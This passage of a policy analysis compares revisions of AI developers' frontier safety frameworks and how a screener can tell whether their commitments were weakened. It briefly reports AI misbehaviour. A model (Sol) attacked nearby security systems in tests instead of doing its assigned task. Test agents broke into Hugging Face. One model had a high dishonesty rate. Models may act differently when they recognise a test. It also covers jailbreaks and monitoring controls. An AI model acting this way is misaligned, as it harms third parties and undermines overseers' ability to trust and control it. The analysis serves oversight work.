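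Other parts of the revision are stricter. Meta added loss of control over AI systems to the risks it covers, so a model can now also be rated High for that risk. Meta also replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the main standard for the High and Critical levels, according to its change log. A model now has to be only a material factor in an outcome, rather than the "essential controlling factor". This matters mostly for Critical, because version 1.1 already rated a model High for "significant uplift". Zhu codes the change for High models as weakened and flags it as mixed. The change would still count as weaker under the permitted-conduct test, even with a wider trigger, because Meta may now release the filtered chemical-weapon model.

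Meta added 57 commitments to its framework, and *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous". That may be true of the framework as a whole, but none of the additions prohibits releasing a High model with validated mitigations, so they don't change the finding about that safeguard.

### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Before Google DeepMind makes a model with a critical capability generally available, a governance body must approve its safety case, an argument that the developer has reduced the risks to an appropriate level. Version 2.0 of the company's framework added that the safety case "will be updated" after deployment in light of red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and changes to the company's threat models (Google DeepMind, 2025). In version 3.0, from September 2025, safety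 cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" (quoted in Zhu).

The verb drops two rungs on the ladder, and "if deemed necessary" leaves the decision to Google. The requirement is also weaker under the permitted-conduct test. If red-teaming after release reveals a way around the filters, version 3.0 allows Google to decide that the safety case needs no update. Under version 2.0, Google could have delayed the update for a long time because there was no deadline, but it could not have decided never to make one.

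It is less clear that Google reduced a required safeguard. Google DeepMind gave up a duty to revisit its argument that its filters were good enough, but this passage never required the company to repair them. Even in version 2.0, it said only that the safeguards themselves "may be updated as well". A screener should report a weaker commitment to review safeguards, without claiming that a safeguard disappeared.

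Google also strengthened its safety-case process in version 3.0. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that reviews would now cover large internal deployments of models that are highly capable at AI research, but did not mention the looser rule on updates. A screener will record one strengthening and one weakening if they treat the review before deployment and the update after it as two commitments, or one mixed change if they treat the safety-case process as a single commitment.

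Some requirements become weaker without a change of verb. Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lets the company consider rival models when deciding whether its own mitigations are adequate. Google reasons that releasing its model probably adds little risk if a similarly capable one is already public with few mitigations. Zhu counts this as a weakening because version 2.0 did not let such comparisons inform deployment decisions.

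The two methods can also give different results. In version 2.0, governance bodies "such as" three named councils approved the plan for responding to a dangerous model. Version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function", and Zhu records a weakening. Under the permitted-conduct test, the change is not a weakening on this point, because "such as" already allowed Google to use a different body. Zhu's own rule for lists, which treats items after "such as" as illustrations, seems to lead to the same result as the test.

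### Changes in both directions

Changes that make a commitment stricter in one respect and looser in another are common. Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments and flagged 54 as mixed in this way. Zhu codes every mixed change as weakened. The permitted-conduct test gives the same result, because a mixed change permits something the old wording did not.

A developer could fairly object that this rule inflates the count. Fifty employees with hardware keys may pose less risk than twenty with passwords, but a company that made that change would get the same code as one that only raised the limit from twenty to fifty. The rule also resolves every doubtful case against the developer.

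For a single finding this does little harm, provided that the screener reports both halves of the change. A reader can then decide whether the keys make up for the extra thirty people. The objection has more force against totals, where the details disappear, but the totals can be recalculated:

| Treatment of mixed changes | Weakened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as weakened, as Zhu does | 230 of 306 | 75% |
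| Leave them out | 177 of 252 | 70% |
| Count them all as strengthened | 177 of 306 | 58% |

Most of the changes are weakenings, even when every mixed change counts in the developers' favour. The 230 include removals and relocations, and excluding the eight relocations leaves the share at 75%.

These figures cover only commitments that already existed. When developers materially changed one of these, they weakened it about three-quarters of the time. The same revisions also added 173 new commitments, and counting those lowers the share of weakenings to 48% of all material changes.

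### Revisions that mostly strengthened

The majority was not uniform across the twelve revisions that Zhu traced.

| Revision | Weakened, of traced changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 30 of 32 | 94% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 of 60 | 93% |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 of 57 | 82% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 of 23 | 74% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 of 15 | 73% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 of 34 | 71% |
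| Microsoft, version 1 to February 2026 | 9 of 13 | 69% |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 of 27 | 63% |
| xAI, two drafts in February 2025 | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 of 24 | 46% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 of 16 | 38% |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 of 4 | 25% |

The two smallest xAI revisions contain only five traced changes between them, too few to show much about direction. Anthropic's two revisions account for 103 of the 230 weakenings, but the overall result does not depend on them. The share of weakenings is 67% without Anthropic, and between 73% and 78% when any other single developer is left out.

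Google DeepMind's version 3.1, from April 2026, is the clearest case of a revision that mostly strengthened existing commitments. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by Flynn and colleagues, reports that a new Security Level 2+ raised expectations for protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state attackers. It also reports a new set of lower capability levels, which Google uses to spot less extreme risks sooner.

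Meta's revision strengthened 13 existing commitments and weakened 11, but counting them this way weights every change equally. One of the 11 changed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which lets Meta release models it had promised to withhold. A screener who reported only whether more commitments were strengthened or weakened would describe the revision as a strengthening and miss this change.

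## When a specific safeguard is replaced by an outcome or by "reasonable measures"

Suppose a company replaces the two-officer rule for copying model weights with a promise to take "reasonable measures". The company could then have one officer approve each copy and use software to block any transfer without that approval. Hardly anyone would call that unreasonable, but the old rule forbade it, so the change counts as a reduction under the permitted-conduct test.

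A reader learns very little from that answer, because deleting a named measure nearly always permits something new, even when security improves. To say how far the minimum requirement fell, the screener would have to know the weakest arrangement that still counts as reasonable. A log of who opened which file might be enough, depending on who judges, on what evidence, and when. The company's security chief might accept the log, while an outside auditor might want to see a simulated theft. An auditor who accepted the log in January might reject it in June, after an employee has stolen the model weights.

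A screener can keep the test usable by running it once for each person who might plausibly be the judge. If the old text forbade some conduct that all of these judges would accept under the new text, as with the single officer with blocking software, the reduction is certain. If only some of them would accept it, as with the bare log, the screener can report only a possible reduction.

Existing frameworks often don't specify who judges whether a measure is adequate or what evidence that judgment requires. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reviewed the fuller frameworks that five leading developers published as legal deadlines approached, and found that they sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

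### How far each kind of wording fixes the floor

Outcome-based requirements vary in how much they leave to the judgment of whoever assesses compliance. xAI, which develops the Grok models, used several kinds in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of December 2025 and in the 2026 version that replaced it six months later. The table also includes version 2 of OpenAI's framework and orders the wordings from least to most open to judgment.

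| Kind of wording | Example | What the text fixes | What someone must still judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured result | Dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on the MASK test (xAI, December 2025) | The test and the pass mark | Whether the developer ran the test properly |
| Named attacker | Security "sufficient to prevent" theft by "a motivated non-state actor" (xAI, December 2025) | The kind of attacker who must fail | How skilled and well funded that attacker is |
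| Named harm | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm (OpenAI, version 2) | The harm: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | How much risk may remain |
| Reasonableness standard | "Appropriate safety mitigations" (xAI, June 2026) | The general subject | Nearly everything else |

Published scales of security levels can make the wording in the second row more precise by describing what each class of attacker can do. The ranking reflects only how precisely a wording sets the minimum requirement, which may still be very low. For example, a model that lied in 49 of 100 test cases would have met xAI's limit on dishonesty.

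Researchers have also measured how vague such terms seem to readers. Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues (2016), in *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception*, collected vague terms from 15 privacy policies. They sorted them into conditions ("as needed"), generalisations ("typically"), modal verbs ("may") and quantifiers ("some"). People then compared statements two at a time, and the researchers ranked the wordings with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each wording i a positive score s(i) such that

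P(a reader finds i vaguer than j) = s(i) ÷ (s(i) + s(j))

A wording that scores three times as high as another would therefore seem vaguer in three out of four comparisons. Combining vague terms could raise or lower the overall vagueness, so a screener can't simply count them. In another survey, people became less willing to share personal information as the statements grew vaguer.

The same method could rank "sufficient", "appropriate" and "reasonable" for safety frameworks, and it would be less arbitrary than relying on one screener's judgment. But it would measure readers' impressions, and readers would find "less than 1 in 2" very clear.

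### xAI's limit on dishonesty

The MASK test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. In December 2025, xAI said that it would deploy a system only with "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on MASK. In June 2026, it replaced this limit with a qualitative criterion and now proceeds only if a model's risks "are determined to be acceptable". The decision reflects "an overall judgment" of the evidence. xAI's section on this decision mentions thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins but gives no number for any of them. It also gives no number to replace xAI's other limit, which required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

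According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in the week after it published an earlier framework with the same 50% limit. The model card gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, so anyone could see that the release exceeded the limit. xAI argued in the card that this was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. Under the June text, xAI could accept its own argument, determine that the risk was acceptable, and comply. The new language therefore permits a release that the earlier limit ruled out, so long as xAI is the judge.

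xAI had little reason to keep the old limit, which the same critic called "comically bad". The new criterion applies to developing a model as well as releasing it, and a strict judge could use it to require far more honesty than the old limit did. But the text doesn't require xAI to be strict, and xAI could have chosen a better number instead of removing the limit.

Even a numeric threshold can be unclear if the test behind it is modified. In April 2026, while the December framework was still in force, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) described measuring honesty with "a modified version of the MASK dataset". The modified questions may be easier or harder than the originals. Outsiders can't tell whether a model that passes one version would pass the other unless someone runs both on the same model.

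xAI's security wording changed in both directions. In December, xAI described its standards as sufficient to prevent theft by a motivated non-state actor. In June, it promised to keep a Security Goal naming the attackers that its measures "are designed to protect against", including insiders and state-sponsored actors. The new list includes more dangerous attackers, but a measure designed to stop a spy agency may still fail to stop one. If a criminal gang stole the weights, the December statement would be false, while the June statement could still be true.

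### OpenAI's limit on risk after safeguards

OpenAI's April 2025 revision is harder to judge because both versions are outcome-based. Under the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, once without safeguards and once with them. It set this limit on release: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed."

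For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model was rated medium if it gave meaningful help to experts, and high if it gave such help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course. OpenAI could choose its own safeguards, but it could not release a model that would still help a biology student make a weapon with those safeguards in place.

Version 2 requires a model rated High to have "safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release. OpenAI still rates what a model can do, but it no longer requires the model's rating with safeguards in place to stay below a fixed level. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and may accept "any residual risks". The board can reverse the decision.

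OpenAI justified the change in its change log by calling it a "flawed approach" to rerun capability tests on the safeguarded model. The criticism has some merit, because such a test shows whether the model refuses dangerous questions but not whether a monitoring team would ban the user after the third question, or whether an identity check would have kept that user out.

Even so, the permitted-conduct test identifies a release that version 2 allows and the Beta did not. Skilled testers might still be able to trick a model that usually refuses weapons questions into coaching a student. The Beta's tests covered the "worst known case", so this model would be rated high and its general release blocked. Under version 2, OpenAI could release it if monitors were likely to stop the student before serious harm occurred. Monitoring was arguably always a mitigation, and the Beta did allow that restricting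 a model to trusted parties might lower the risk. But the Beta's stated method was to run "the same evaluations" on the model with its mitigations, and this model would fail them.

Version 2 gives no figure for how many such students monitoring must catch, so it is unclear how far the minimum requirement fell. Monitoring might protect the public better than a refusal rate if it catches nearly all of them, but not if it catches half.

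### Testing the claim of "stronger requirements"

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements for what it means to 'sufficiently minimize' those risks in practice". The Beta did not set its limit in those words, so a screener has no earlier version of the requirement to compare with the new one. Comparing the safeguards and checks subject by subject gives mixed results.

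| Subject | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on release | Rating of medium or below after mitigations | Risk "sufficiently" minimized | Looser |
| Evidence about safeguards | Rerun the capability tests | Report on each route to harm, with a way to measure each safeguard and a threshold for it | Stricter |
| Security for High models | Measures that OpenAI "might require" | Practices that OpenAI "will require" | Stricter |
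| Harm by the model itself | Evidence of alignment at the critical level | Also safeguards for large-scale internal use of models rated High in cybersecurity | Stricter |
| Outside checks | Independent third parties "will" audit evaluations and mitigations | Outside testing if OpenAI decides it is warranted and can get it | Looser |
| Persuasion | Covered by the limit on release | Outside the framework | Looser |

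OpenAI's best case that its new requirements are at least as strict as the old ones is in security. The Beta promised security designed to prevent theft and listed measures this "might require", such as a strict approval process for access. Version 2 requires specific measures, including multi-factor login, staff on call around the clock and regular outside audits. A company without these could have argued that it complied with the Beta, but not with version 2. However, the Beta's promise was open-ended, and a demanding judge might have read it as requiring more than the new list does. When the older text is vague, a screener can't prove that the new requirements are at least as strict, because nobody knows exactly what the old ones were.

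In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish rules that name a technology, rules that set a level of performance, and rules that require a firm to plan and document how it will manage a risk. They recommend the third kind where firms differ too much for one technology to suit them all and regulators cannot easily measure the results. Version 2's stricter rule on evidence is of this third kind, since it requires OpenAI to write a report that links every identified route to harm with a safeguard. But Version 2 also lowers the level of performance that the report must demonstrate. OpenAI's claim is therefore fair about the paperwork and the analysis behind it, but it doesn't show that the released model must be safer.

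*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reaches a similar view, although it calls version 2 "clearly better" and praises its attention to misaligned models inside the company. It notes that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### When a rival releases a dangerous model

The Beta's limit did not depend on other companies. Version 2 has a clause for the case where a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires if it has rigorously confirmed that this happened and meets three conditions:

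- It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reasoning resembles Google's for taking rival models into account. The conditions stop OpenAI from just copying the rival's safeguards. But if the rival had none, a single weak filter would be "more protective", so only the condition about overall risk would stop OpenAI from reducing its safeguards to that level. OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met. In its change log, OpenAI wrote that it would "clarify" its focus on marginal risk, although the Beta contained no such clause.

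A screener who read only this clause would miss a second way for rivals to affect the floor. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from models that other companies have deployed, and none of the clause's conditions applies to that factor. By contrast, version 2's High threshold for biology and chemistry compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so more capable models released since then do not make the threshold harder to reach.

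### Astra and the unfinished rewrite

OpenAI first applied the standard at its Critical level in 2026. Version 2 commits the company to halting development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it kept its largest planned training run on hold and many other jobs paused, but continued smaller-scale training. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk for release.

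OpenAI decided the two questions that determine whether the smaller-scale training broke the commitment to halt: when Astra reached the Critical level, and whether the controls in force in August amounted to a specified standard.

OpenAI published some of its evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests about hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In tests designed to tempt the models into attacking nearby security systems instead of solving their assigned task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitoring to back up the refusals and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, which shows that a loosely worded standard can still constrain a company. But version 2 doesn't set a sufficient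 refusal rate, so a reader can't tell whether 91.5% was barely enough or whether 80% would have been acceptable.

OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but Astra became Critical before the update. In August, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was under way. The headline refers to an incident in which agents running an OpenAI cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text.

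OpenAI has published a series of posts with the detail that version 2 lacks. In August, it required monitoring whenever anyone runs Astra with tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers safeguards from research to public release. Citing that post, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. Version 2 gives no figures for monitors' response times and mentions them only as a possible way to assess safeguards.

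When the rewritten framework appears, a screener should compare it with version 2 and, separately, with these posts. If OpenAI promised only "appropriate monitoring", the framework's minimum requirements would stay roughly the same, but the company would have left out figures it was already willing to publish elsewhere.

### Arguments for and against open wording

Anthropic has also moved from listed controls towards outcomes, and developers have good reasons to avoid naming measures. One is that named controls go out of date. The Hugging Face incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain OpenAI's most capable models, so a framework that required only isolation would have been inadequate. But a developer can keep a named measure as a minimum and allow itself to substitute a better one. OpenAI responded to the incident with a list of specific new requirements,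 which suggests that a company can name measures once it understands a risk.

Legal theory offers a more general defence. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is set before anyone drives, while whoever judges the case later decides much of what a ban on "excessive speed" means. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule makes sense when the same situation comes up often and a standard when situations are rare and varied. New kinds of dangerous AI capability seem rare and varied, which would favour a standard.

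Releases, however, are not rare, and OpenAI gave more frequent deployments as one reason for writing version 2. Kaplow also assumes an adjudicator, whose published decisions can gradually turn a vague standard into something more like a rule. When a developer promises "sufficient" safeguards, it normally decides for itself what counts as sufficient, and outsiders may never learn which safeguards it considered insufficient.

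People can also follow a checklist without protecting anything, as when two careless officers approve every request. Requiring a result instead avoids this only if the test resembles real conditions. *The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017) examines how Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then. AI developers face a similar problem, and xAI warned in December 2025 that a system that can recognise a test may behave differently during it. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) also concludes that, although regulating by results is popular, the case for it remained largely theoretical.

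Developers also learn, as OpenAI's criticism of its old tests shows. What OpenAI learned justified a better way of assessing safeguards, but it did not require the company to drop the limit on remaining risk. OpenAI could, for instance, have stated how often testers with a given budget may get weapons advice past all the safeguards together. Setting such a number honestly would be difficult, and a bad one might give false comfort, as xAI's did.

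The main argument against open wording is that outsiders can't check whether a company has met it. They can read that Astra's safeguards are sufficient, but they have no set threshold to judge them against. OpenAI can answer that it publishes its reasoning for major releases and that outside experts test some models. This gives readers evidence to debate, although version 2 lets OpenAI decide when outside testing is warranted.

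Critics also object that the developer grades itself. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without it. This was already true under the Beta, before version 2. xAI also ran MASK on its own models. Self-grading does less damage when there is a numeric threshold, because the developer must then either fail itself publicly or explain why the failure doesn't matter, as xAI had to for its coding model.

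### What a court can do with "reasonable"

A lawyer might object that "reasonable" has a usable meaning, since courts apply it every day in negligence cases. The 2018 US federal appeals court decision in *LabMD v. FTC* shows both the strength and the limit of this objection. LabMD was a medical laboratory whose billing manager had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, exposing a file of personal data on about 9,300 patients. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such data.

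The court threw out the order. It was willing to assume that careless security could be an unfair business practice, so a loose standard might still support a finding of fault after the event. But the order was a command about future conduct, and it contained "precious little about how this is to be accomplished". The judges imagined the FTC returning to court because LabMD had left out some measure. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable programme must include it, LabMD's expert would testify that it need not, and nothing in the order would help the court choose.

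The FTC then made its orders more specific. *New and Improved FTC Data Security Orders* (Smith, 2020), by the head of its consumer protection bureau, describes seven orders from 2019. They still required companies to run a comprehensive security programme, but also named safeguards such as yearly staff training, access controls, monitoring for security incidents, software patching and encryption. Outside assessors had to identify the evidence for their conclusions, and a senior manager had to certify compliance every year.

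The ruling concerned a federal agency's order, so it does not decide how a California court would read a developer's own promise under SB 53. But if the state accused a developer of failing to take "reasonable measures", the two sides' experts would probably have the same dispute. It would be much easier to prove that a developer had promised multi-factor login and not installed it.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework already resembles the newer FTC orders in how it handles security safeguards, with a general aim and a list of required practices. For deployment safeguards, it requires only the general aim and lists possible measures as examples.

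## Common scales for comparing differently worded safeguards

Under the permitted-conduct test, replacing two officers with one officer and blocking software is a reduction, even if the software would stop more thieves. To credit the company for a better measure, a screener needs a common scale to judge whether the new safeguards are at least as strong as the old ones. Security researchers have built one for the theft of model weights, but no scale for deployment safeguards is as widely accepted.

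### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the class of attacker each should stop. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and AI company staff. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and estimates how feasible each is for five classes of attacker. It generally assigns each protective measure to the lowest level at which the attack it counters becomes feasible.

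| Level | Attackers to be stopped | Some measures that first appear at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, a log of access to sensitive files |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and company insiders | Approval by more than one person, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
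| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 3 also has every measure from levels 1 and 2. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun turning level 5 into detailed requirements for AI data centres.

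Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's levels directly, recommending one for each dangerous capability it tracks. Other frameworks have to be translated into those levels. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework lists security controls, while xAI's names the attackers its measures are meant to stop.

A screener should also check what a level protects, because a promise of "level 3" could refer to more than one scale. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes another five levels for protecting the methods and know-how behind AI systems, which a thief might learn from a short conversation.

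### Placing a framework on the scale

If a framework names an attacker, the screener looks for the RAND level whose definition includes that attacker. If the framework names measures, the screener compares them with RAND's benchmark, which lists the minimum measures for each level.

A single measure can't establish a security level. The two-officer rule resembles an item in the level 3 benchmark, but a company that promised only this rule would not reach level 3, or even level 1. A thief could still steal a forgotten copy of the weights from a poorly protected server without involving the officers. RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. The screener therefore has to assign a level based on all of a version's security commitments together.

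In OpenAI's list, for example, multi-factor login belongs to RAND's level 1, while staff on call around the clock and regular outside audits roughly match level 2 items. Extra approvals for access would point to level 3, but OpenAI says only that it "may require" them. On these entries alone, the list looks like level 2. Before reporting this result, the screener would have to check the remaining entries and look for level 2 measures that OpenAI left out.

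The attackers named in xAI's frameworks are harder to assign to a level. The "motivated non-state actor" in the December 2025 version could be a lone professional hacker (level 2) or a crime syndicate (level 3). The June 2026 version names state-sponsored actors, which suggests level 4, but it also weakens xAI's promise to stop attackers. A single level cannot represent both changes, so a screener should record the attacker and the strength of the promise separately.

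RAND's third level also combines very different attackers, outside criminal groups and a company's own employees, because defending against them takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. Level 2 does not cover insiders, so a company that could stop criminal groups but not its own employees would fall between the two levels. Google DeepMind's Security Level 2+, which raised expectations for protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, suggests that developers need finer steps between these levels.

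RAND intended the benchmarks as a starting point for security teams rather than a test of compliance, and it accepts that a company might reach the same goal in a slightly different way. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more at higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every kind of attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also agreed more on which measures belonged at a level than on which mattered most, so it is difficult to say how much protection a company loses when it drops one measure from a long list.

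RAND expects to correct the benchmarks over time. A screener should use the same edition of the benchmarks for both versions of a framework, because otherwise a change in the scale could look like a change in the commitment.

### Comparing ranges

Assigning a level depends heavily on judgment, so a range often reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. Suppose a company's old framework lists a dozen security controls. Experts agree that the controls would stop a professional hacker but disagree about whether they would stop a crime syndicate, so the screener records levels 2 to 3.

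The new framework replaces the list with an outcome: "Our model weights are secure against the attackers we expect to face." A strict reader would expect those attackers to include crime syndicates, which means level 3. But a company that expected only amateurs could comply at level 1, so the new range is 1 to 3.

The most demanding reading is level 3 in both versions, but the minimum has fallen from level 2 to level 1, because the company decides which attackers it expects and can choose the least demanding answer. If the old controls would have stopped a crime syndicate, the minimum has fallen by two levels. The screener can therefore report a reduction of at least one level.

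Now suppose the new framework contains a different list of controls, and experts place that list anywhere from level 1 to level 3. The ranges are the same as before, but this time they don't show whether the requirement was weakened. The company must install the whole list, so it can't choose the weakest reading, and the range reflects only the experts' uncertainty about how well the controls work. The requirement might have dropped from level 3 to level 1, or risen from level 2 to level 3.

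More generally, let the old floor lie somewhere from a to b and the new floor somewhere from c to d:

- if d < a, the floor fell
- if c ≥ b, the floor did not fall
- otherwise, the ranges give no verdict

If the developer can choose how to read the new text, that text's floor is c, so c < a is enough to show a reduction.

Comparing midpoints, which fall from 2.5 to 2 in both examples, would treat the steps between levels as equal, but RAND notes that the cost and effort rise significantly as the levels increase. It would also indicate a reduction in the second example, where the evidence does not support a conclusion.

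A scale misses any change too small to move a framework to another level. A company could raise the number of employees with access to its weights from 20 to 50 and stay at level 2. The permitted-conduct test catches that change, so a screener should report both whether the text permits something new and whether the overall level fell.

### Why deployment safeguards have no settled scale

For deployment safeguards, the closest counterpart to RAND's levels is the effort skilled testers need to defeat the safeguards. A developer's framework might promise that a team of experts would need at least 20 hours to get weapons advice out of its model. If the next version of the framework promised 5 hours under the same conditions, the reduction would be obvious.

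The main difficulty is the test conditions. Testers who know how a filter works will usually defeat it sooner than testers who have to guess, and getting one forbidden answer is easier than finding a trick that works for every question. The first success may also matter more than the time it took, because if someone posts a working trick online, others can copy it in minutes. RAND raises a similar problem with judging security by the cost of an attack, because states can reuse hacking tools many times after paying to develop them.

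A refusal rate is easier to measure. But Meta's example criterion and OpenAI's result for Astra are based on different questions and attacks, so comparing them does not show which company's safeguards are stronger.

A refusal rate also leaves out how often someone can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

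P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If a filter stops 90% of attempts, a person who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. If a monitoring team bans that person after three attempts, the chance falls to 27%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not, since people learn from their failures and a model may refuse the same question every time. Even so, two companies with identical filters could offer very different protection. A developer that removed the ban would weaken its safeguards without changing the share of attempts its filter stops.

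One could instead measure the harm that remains after all the safeguards have worked together. This comes closest to what the public cares about, and would properly count what monitoring and identity checks contribute. But it requires estimates of how many people will attempt misuse, how many will succeed and how much damage they will do. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies published probability or severity scores for the risks they had modelled.

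Stelling and colleagues also found that companies specify security safeguards more precisely than deployment safeguards. A hypothetical company that adopted the best commitment any developer had made on each criterion would score 74% for security measures but only 40% for deployment measures. They suggest that security teams can draw on established cybersecurity practice, while deployment safeguards for AI have no equivalent history.

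Until researchers agree on one scale, a screener can use several. If both versions give figures for testing effort and refusal rate under the same conditions, the safeguards have become weaker on those measures when at least one figure falls and neither rises. If one rises and the other falls, the screener should report them separately, because there is no agreed way to convert hours of effort into percentage points of refusals. If the old version specifies only 20 hours of effort and the new one only a 95% refusal rate, the screener needs test results for both safeguards to compare them.

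### Requiring proof that a substitute is equivalent

Some rule systems require an organisation that wants to replace a measure to prove that the replacement is good enough. PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards, has done this since version 4.0 in 2022. Most of its requirements pair a defined control with an objective. For example, one control is to lock an account after at most ten failed login attempts, and its objective is to stop anyone guessing the login through repeated online attempts.

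A business may replace that control with one of its own, such as a delay that grows after each failure, but it must document the new control, analyse the risk, test the control and show that it protects at least as well as the original. An assessor then designs tests for the new control and checks the evidence. The standard doesn't allow such substitutes for a few requirements, such as the ban on keeping a card's security code after a payment has gone through.

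An AI developer could word its commitments in the same way: "Two security officers must approve every copy of the weights, so that no employee acting alone can copy them. We may use another measure once an outside assessor has confirmed through testing that it achieves this result." The developer could then adopt better technology, and outsiders would still know the minimum required. This answers the complaint that named controls go out of date, although the developer would have to pay for the assessment.

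The result depends on how well the objective captures what the control did. This objective mentions only lone employees, so a substitute could pass every test and still lose the old rule's check on conspirators. A screener should therefore compare the old control with the objective before accepting the assessor's verdict. US nuclear regulation includes a related test of whether a change to a plant's plans reduces their effectiveness.

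The EU's code of practice also attaches objectives to security measures. A developer that signs it must set a "Security Goal", the term xAI adopted in June 2026, naming the attackers its measures should protect against. The code then lists measures under particular objectives. Under the objective of accounting for every copy of an unreleased model's weights, for example, it lists a secure register of the devices and places that store them. A developer may replace a listed measure, perhaps because its computer systems are organised differently, but the alternative must achieve the same objective.

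If a signatory deleted the register from its framework, it could not simply stop tracking copies and still comply with the code. A screener should report that the framework now requires less but that the code still sets a minimum. Unlike PCI DSS, the code does not require a separate risk analysis and specially designed tests for each substitute, so outsiders may have less evidence that a substitute works. The code also lets developers introduce security measures in stages as their models become more capable, so a missing measure may not be due yet.

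### Finding the stricter of two requirements

Companies that operate in several states face a problem much like the screener's, because each state words its laws differently. In *A cross-domain empirical study and legal evaluation*, Gordon and Breaux (2013) developed requirements water marking, a method that lines up matching requirements and reduces them to a single standard. Where laws differ, a high standard, or high water mark, follows the stricter requirement, while a low standard follows the more lenient one. *The regulatory world and the machine* (Gordon, 2013) adds that users can trace each combined requirement back to the original legal text.

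If one state gives a company 30 days to tell customers about a data breach and another gives it 60, the high water mark is 30 days. A company that meets it satisfies both laws.

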